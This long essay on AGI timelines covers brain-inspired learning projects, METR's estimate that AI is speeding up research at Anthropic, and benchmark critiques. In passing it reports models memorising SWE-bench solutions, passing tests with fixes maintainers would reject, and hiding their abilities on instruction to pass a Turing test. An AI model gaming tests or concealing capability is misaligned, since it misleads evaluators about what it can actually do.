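Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, which constantly predicts what comes next. A year later he co-founded Numenta to turn the theory into software. The software found some use in spotting unusual readings in data streams, such as those from computer servers. By the early 2020s Numenta was also selling a way to run ordinary language models faster. In 2024 it launched an open-source project based on Hawkins's later theory that the cortex holds thousands of overlapping models of the same object. In the project's early experiments, the system learned to recognise household objects by moving a simulated sensor over them.

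Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left and started Vicarious in 2010. In 2017 he and his colleagues published a vision model in *Science* that drew on research about the visual cortex. It could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep programs out, including about two-thirds of those from Google's reCAPTCHA. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat deep networks while using a 300th as much training data.

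That was a large gain in data efficiency, but the model did not become a general learner. It treated an image as a set of objects with outlines and surfaces, which suits letters very well. Vicarious moved into industrial robots. In 2022 Alphabet bought the company for its robotics business, and George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind.

Both programmes had money, talented people and more than ten years. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another, and that the working simulations are toys. So a big efficiency gain on one task is weak evidence that a general method is near. But most AI researchers ignored deep learning until 2012, and someone judging it by its record in 2011 would not have predicted its later success.

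### Does a missing method mean a long wait?

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that today's AI lacks something basic and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Bouchard lists six unsolved problems, including data efficiency, continual learning, learning from video, and planning tasks made up of many smaller ones. Because each needs basic research, and nobody can say how long that takes, Bouchard thinks success within five to ten years is very unlikely and sees no way to tell whether it will take 30 years or 120.

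The list is useful, but Bouchard goes too far in claiming that language models have made no progress on any of these problems. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and planned its way through them. The inference also has a gap, because the wait for a solution nobody knows yet could be long or short, and ignorance alone can't make the early dates very unlikely.

Suppose the median wait for a new learning method is 15 years, the middle of Byrnes's range, and the chance of discovering one is the same in every year until it happens. That chance is then about 4.5 percent a year, or about 21 percent over five years. Someone who accepts these assumptions should expect a long wait but still take the possibility of an early discovery seriously.

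### What METR found at Anthropic

The calculation assumes that research continues at its present pace, and AI may already be changing that pace. The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

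The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR puts the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions in the analysis.

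The ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 because of this figure.

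In the interviews, one researcher said that coding an idea and getting an experiment to run used to take a day or two, but that with AI it is now worth trying several ideas to see which work. Some researchers hand ten ideas at a time to AI agents. Others have AI monitor experiments or take measurements that used to be too much trouble. However, METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, and researchers spoke only of "signs of life".

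Outsiders can see the trend in scores but little of the evidence for how much AI contributed to it. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, saying that they could help other developers. It also pulled out partway through a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

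METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy also defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition, and Cotra thinks it already has.

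### Why a doubling implies much faster researchers

Making researchers twice as productive would not double the pace of progress. Cotra explains why in three steps.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues give a similar answer. At those rates, algorithms get three times better and computation grows 3.75-fold each year. Algorithms therefore supply about 45 percent of progress on a logarithmic scale, and would have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate.

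Second, finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. If both matter equally, a simple formula is

rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

With the same amount of computation, researchers have to do four times as much work to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as much to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten, meaning that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, but she calls this estimate very uncertain.

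Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12, which agrees well, but self-reports can be too high. Counts of code are weaker evidence. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that eight times as much code still implies more than twice the research output if the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

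### Which parts of research can AI do?

AI is best at research tasks that can be clearly scored. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test of how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast.

OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimates that its agents finished without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that delivers models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so OpenAI evidently finds the help valuable even though more than half of these tasks still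 need a person. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over and may have kept the ones they expected AI to fail.

Developing a new learning method requires deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as completing tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research and 24 human experts. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill made no difference. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computation for experiments, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

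That result weakens the common view that AI can write code but not choose experiments. If it holds for larger projects, limited computing power would also matter less, because a company could learn more than twice as much from the same chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, and choosing a good experiment for a given problem is easier than noticing that a whole field has been working on the wrong problem. Epoch AI also noticed in its own tests that the models tend to reuse existing ideas, which would hinder a search for a new learning method.

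### Could AI find the method it lacks?

AI could in principle discover a more efficient way to learn, even if its own learning is inefficient. Evolution produced efficient learners without understanding anything, though it took hundreds of millions of years. A language model doesn't have to learn like a child to work out how children learn, just as an engineer doesn't have to fly to design an aeroplane. AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

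The search for a method that learns from little data suits AI well in one respect, because each candidate can be tested on a small dataset. Small BabyLM models train in minutes and a program can score them, so AI agents could try enormous numbers of ideas and keep those that work.

The danger is that they would find something like the Slowrun's ensembles, which improve the score without learning much like a person. A better test would be whether a system becomes good at an unfamiliar job over several months, but each result would take that long, and a person may have to judge it. A real test of human-like learning is hard to score because such learning is valuable mostly in work that is hard to score.

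Limited computation could also slow the search. In Cotra's formula, researchers who work ten times as fast with the same computation make discoveries only about 3.2 times as fast. The formula may be optimistic, because it assumes that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs to finish, even infinitely fast researchers could only halve its length. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that most of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

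How much this matters depends on whether Byrnes is right about hardware. If ten chips can train a human-level learner in three weeks, a company with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 attempts at once, and only a shortage of good ideas would hold it back. If the method works only in a network with trillions of parameters, each attempt would occupy much of a data centre, and AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. AI could therefore find the method soonest if it needs little computing power. Byrnes doubts that language models will find it, and says he isn't sure it would matter if they did, because he is more worried about what happens afterwards.

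People who expect slower change can fairly reply that research can speed up without changing direction. Genewein and colleagues note that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small improvements, with few breakthroughs as large as the transformer. They treat self-improvement and a new kind of AI as separate paths beyond human-level AI, although both could happen at once. They also warn that self-reinforcing growth normally meets some limit, and that nobody knows where that limit lies for AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects.

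While present methods bring in billions of dollars and keep improving, companies also have a commercial reason to spend their AI researchers' time on the next model rather than on finding a new learning method. If present methods stalled, that incentive would reverse, and a company could turn a very large automated workforce to the search within weeks.

In the earlier calculation, the expected wait depends on which kind of research AI speeds up. If AI doubled the yearly rate at which researchers find basic new methods, the median wait would fall from 15 years to seven and a half, and the chance of success within five years would rise from about 21 to 37 percent. A tenfold increase would cut the median to 18 months and raise the chance to 90 percent. If AI only speeds up improvements to known methods, the median stays at 15 years. METR's study doesn't settle which of these cases is closest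 to the truth, because it measured how fast scores rose, and scores can rise quickly without any basic discovery.

Even a slow search for a much better learning method could succeed without the public knowing. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors, and a company that found such a method would have a far stronger reason to keep it secret.

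## Which indicators would show real progress?

If a company kept a better learning method secret, outsiders would have to infer that it existed from what new systems can do. That would be difficult, because AI has already done well on tests that researchers designed to show whether a machine can talk, reason or do skilled work, and the results did little to settle the question.

### Three tests that settled little

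The oldest indicator is Turing's imitation game, which GPT-4.5 has passed. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and ran their experiment twice, first with 126 psychology students and then with 158 paid online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the interrogator. Longer messages from the machine took longer to arrive, to imitate typing.

The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the person. If they couldn't tell the two apart, the figure would be about 50 percent.

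| Machine | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a young person | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a young person | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without that instruction | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, without that instruction | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, without that instruction | 17% | 25% |

The students were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask about lunch spots on their own campus. So whether a machine passes depends partly on who is judging.

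The instruction told GPT-4.5 to act as a 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. It passed the Turing test by hiding most of what it could do. ELIZA fooled some interrogators because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures resemblance to people and doesn't directly measure intelligence. The result also gives little reason to change a forecast, because someone who thinks language models only imitate text would have expected a pass as readily as someone who thinks the models reason.

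In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement that a machine couldn't pass through this kind of acting. It uses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The machine has to work out what "it" refers to. Changing one word changes the answer, so grammar alone isn't enough. Levesque also wanted sentences that a program couldn't solve by counting which words usually occur together.

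At the first contest, in 2016, the best program got 58 percent right. By 2019 several language models had passed 90 percent, close to the human score. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the test, later co-wrote a paper that accepted that machines had beaten it but did not conclude that they had common sense. One of the successful models had first trained on about 40,000 similar problems, whereas people need no practice.

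SWE-bench Verified is closer to paid work. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and a program tests each fix a model writes. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard or broken.

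OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the set. At least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16 percent of the whole set was defective. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every defective one would score at most about 84 percent. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training.

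Because of this ceiling, the 2025 survey's forecasters may have been roughly right about models' ability to fix software, even though they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted 88 percent, one of their few forecasts that proved too optimistic. To reach that score, a model would have had to pass some tests that reject correct fixes, which is easiest for a model that has memorised the original fixes.

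The tests also accepted bad work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed AI fixes that had passed the tests, along with the original human fixes, and would have rejected many of the AI ones. The study covers only three of the 12 projects and no model newer than GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how often today's models produce passing fixes that maintainers would reject.

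### What a good indicator needs

The threshold for an indicator has to be set in advance, and precisely enough for two graders to agree on whether a system has met it. Otherwise people can move it later to suit themselves. Under an October 2025 agreement, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, but Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

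Criteria for progress need to be precise as well as written down early. In August 2025 the consultancy Forrester defined AGI by three abilities: learning by itself, collaborating and building tools. After GPT-6 Astra came out, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed with Huang, but it found that Astra had only just passed two of the three criteria and called collaboration "the thin leg", so another grader could have applied the same criteria and concluded that AGI had not arrived.

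The test questions also have to be new to the model. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that developers increasingly train on the tests themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them, and that the resulting systems do worse in slightly different real conditions. Keeping the questions private only partly solves this, as the ARC puzzles showed. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often become too easy within two years, and suggest adding new questions every month or having a program generate them during the test. A stricter approach is to invent a new kind of task and give it to models that were released before it became known.

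A benchmark score should be reported with its data budget, harness and cost. Without the data budget, readers can't tell whether a model learned quickly or needed long practice, as with the Winograd schemas. The harness, which is the software around the model, can matter just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so part of any rise in scores since then may come from the upgrade. The cost shows whether the ability is practical to use.

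Comparisons between models and people also need care. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that people scored 100 percent and leading models scored less than 1 percent. But OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent, so the 100 percent figure made the gap look about twice as large as it was for a typical person.

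Finally, a good indicator is one for which the rival views predict different results. Patel thinks models learn so inefficiently that each new skill needs examples from hundreds of experts. Someone who thinks larger models already learn quickly should expect the number of experts needed for each skill to fall. The number of experts a company hires per skill is therefore more informative than another record in mathematics, which both sides expect.

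### Two attempts at a full scorecard

No single test covers everything people can do, so two groups have tried to measure the full range of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. Most modern intelligence tests draw on this theory.

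The scorecard covers ten abilities worth ten points each, and 100 points means AGI. It lists tasks instead of using a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
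| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These are also the latest official scores. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the scorecard can't show how much the past year's progress has changed the total.

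The most interesting score is the zero for storing memories. A user can put weeks of documents into a prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to cover up a weakness. They say it takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They also admit that a total score can hide such a weakness, since a system could score 90 and still have the equivalent of amnesia.

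Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix this by changing how the scores combine. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. A system that scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another gets 62.5 when p is 1, 50 as p approaches 0, and 40 when p is −1. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 percent and GPT-5 a score of 24 percent.

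The idea is sensible, but the number 24 deserves little trust. If one ability scores exactly zero, the mean is zero whenever p is 0 or less. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny value. A value of one-millionth of full marks gives GPT-5 the 16 percent that Fourati reports for p = 0, but one-thousandth would give about 31 percent, and nobody can measure which value is right. Fourati also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on unrelated scales can agree by chance.

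Other critics object to the rules about what help a system may use. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, asks why looking something up counts as a contortion but writing out intermediate steps doesn't, since both use a strength to make up for a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues for using a list that psychologists had already drawn up, because a system can't pass by excelling at a few convenient abilities. But it notes that they don't say whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at every step. That matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI can do a job.

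A more basic doubt is whether human tests measure the same thing in machines. *Position* (2025) explains the condition a test must meet, which psychologists call measurement invariance. If X is the test result, ξ the underlying ability and g the group a test-taker belongs to, then

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

This means people and machines with the same ability y must have the same chances of getting each score. Repeating a list of 12 digits probably breaks the condition. It is a hard test of working memory for a person, but a model only needs to copy the list from its prompt. The paper's own example of a failure is a personality test, so it doesn't show how many of the ten abilities have this problem.

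The second scorecard comes from Google DeepMind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing how reliable one's own thinking is) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. The procedure has three steps:

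1. The evaluators give the system many private tasks for each faculty, and outsiders check the tasks and results.
2. A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the evaluators report what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile with no total score, so a strong memory can't make up for poor planning. Burnell and colleagues think a system above the median person in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The faculties are related, so the true share is larger, but still a minority.

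DeepMind has published profiles only of imaginary systems because several faculties still lack good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) therefore announced a public contest to create tests for learning, attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition.

In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes building short games that require a player to change plans. In one, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that building the farm had been a critical mistake, then kept building. The failure looks very human, but zxsimon doubts how much such games prove, because scores depend on how the prompt motivates the model, and nobody has shown that these scores predict how well the model works.

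Both scorecards, like most milestones that forecasters use, mainly measure human-like performance. They include learning, but neither limits the data a system may use beforehand.

### Seven indicators to watch

The indicators below measure learning as well as performance. The thresholds are illustrative, and others could reasonably set them higher or lower, as long as they do so before the results come in.

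| Indicator | Current reading | Telling threshold | Whom it would move | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed for a fixed ability | Slowrun: tenfold saving with 100 million tokens | A hundredfold saving with at least 10 billion tokens | People who think human-like learning is decades away | A badly tuned comparison model makes the saving look bigger |
| Adult grammar and in-context learning from 100 million words | BabyLM: about 81% on BLiMP, against 90% for a person; no reliable in-context learning | One model reaches 90%, masters question formation and learns new tasks from a prompt | People who think grammar must be innate, or that neural networks always need vast amounts of text | Help from a larger model brings in hidden data |
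| Unfamiliar tasks with a plain harness | ARC-AGI-3: 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 | Models match the average person on a new kind of test that came out after they did | People who credit high scores to practice | The new test may resemble old ones |
| Skills learned on the job and kept | No standard public test | After a month in a job, a system does it as well as a new employee would, and still can a month later | Patel, and others who see continual learning as the main obstacle | Good notes can pass for skill in simple jobs |
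| Open-ended work at an employee's standard | Epoch AI: no task passed; Remote Labor Index: 41.3% | Epoch accepts half of a fixed list of tasks without changes | Kapoor and colleagues, who see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended work | Clear instructions from a client remove the hardest part |
| Expert data bought per new skill | At least hundreds of experts, according to Patel | Ten experts are enough for a new professional skill | Patel | AI-written examples could replace the experts without any better learning |
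| Speed-up of AI research | METR: AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic | Three times as fast for six months at two companies | People who expect a shortage of computing power to hold research back | Companies control the evidence, and test scores may rise faster than usefulness |

Outsiders can already follow the first three in public competitions. The fourth most directly measures what an employer would notice, but it has no agreed test. A reasonable test would put a system in a real office, forbid its developer to retrain it, and change the job halfway through so that old notes become partly wrong.

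Some results would show more in combination than alone. If systems started meeting Epoch's standard while companies hired more and more experts to write examples, the systems would be performing like humans without learning like them, and progress would stay slow in jobs for which nobody buys data. If open-ended work improved while the number of experts per skill fell, the models would probably be learning better. Total spending on experts wouldn't distinguish these cases, because a company that needs fewer experts per skill may teach its models more skills.

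Indicators must also be able to push the forecast date later. If scores on the Remote Labor Index stopped rising for a year while mathematics and coding kept improving, that would be evidence for the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues describe. Anyone who would explain away that result should not count rising scores as evidence for early arrival.

Sarma and colleagues propose two events that should make planners reconsider long timelines. One is AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Developments in 2026 have shown that neither is precisely defined. Genewein and colleagues report that AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. The same work would take people far longer than several weeks, but an engineer supervised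 the AI, so it isn't clear that the first event has happened. OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of certain research tasks, which is close to half, but that figure covers only two-to-four-hour tasks that staff chose to hand over.

Even so, tracking these numbers takes little effort. Genewein and colleagues think that tracking the share of AI research done by AI could improve forecasts far more than the effort involved would suggest. Sarma and colleagues prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive measure, which is sound advice if the signals don't all come from the same company.

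### How far should one result move a forecast?

Suppose someone believes with 30 percent confidence that a method as data-efficient as a person will arrive by 2030. They decide in advance that a hundredfold saving in data by the end of 2027 has a 40 percent chance of happening if the belief is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. The result is therefore twice as likely if the belief is true. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

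(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 46%

So a result that would make headlines raises this person's estimate from 30 percent to 46, still less than even odds. If the deadline passes without it, the estimate falls to 0.18 / 0.74, or about 24 percent. The drop is smaller because the person didn't think the result very likely in either case.

The same formula applies to the passed Turing test. If a pass was 90 percent likely whether or not the belief was true, confidence in the belief stays at 30 percent.

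A second result that is also twice as likely if the belief is true as if it is false would raise the probability from 46 percent to 63 percent, but only if it is independent of the first. A better BabyLM score a month after the Slowrun result may come from the same technique. If so, the first update already includes most of its value as evidence.

The calculation also shows why people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the future. After the first result, someone who starts at 5 percent should move to about 10, and someone who starts at 80 percent should move to about 89. The sceptic would need more than four independent results of this strength to reach even odds, and there may not be time for that many.

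### Will there be a clear warning?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no signal will get people to agree in advance that such AI is near. He began with a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when the experimenters had told two other people in the room to ignore it.

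In Yudkowsky's account, people look at one another to judge whether reacting would be embarrassing. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so they can leave without looking foolish. He argued that AGI has no equivalent, and that people would keep disagreeing about how close AGI was until almost the end.

He supported this with two cases in which even the inventors couldn't tell how close they were, so outsiders had little chance. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first reactor.

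Yudkowsky had also asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. The prediction was correct, but models passed 90 percent in 2019, only months after the two years ended.

The events of 2026 support part of the argument. Huang and Forrester concluded from GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived, but Marcus, who co-wrote one of the most detailed definitions of AGI, did not. Setting a threshold in advance didn't prevent disagreement either. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, while Anthropic says only that it may do so soon.

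But some forecasters did come to agree before the event they were forecasting. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for an automated coder were more than two years apart. By November, both had changed their minds because of a measurement and expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule this out, since he was writing about general agreement, and these few people had forecast AI together for years and already expected it soon. Their agreement does show that evidence can quickly narrow a large disagreement among people who have written down what they expect.

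The companies had described their pace months before METR's study, but an announcement by a respected outside group may also have made it less embarrassing to say that AI research was speeding up. The simpler explanation for the study's effect is that METR supplied a number where there had been only anecdotes, and both explanations could be true.

A fairer test would be whether the news changed the forecasts of people who didn't already expect AI soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is well suited to this because it includes experts with varied views and answers the same question repeatedly. Its median answer in the spring, before METR's study, was 2050. If the next median is still close to 2050, METR's study, the strongest signal so far, will not have produced agreement, much as Yudkowsky predicted. If the median moves at least a decade earlier, he will have been too pessimistic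 about how people respond to evidence, whether or not the early dates prove right.
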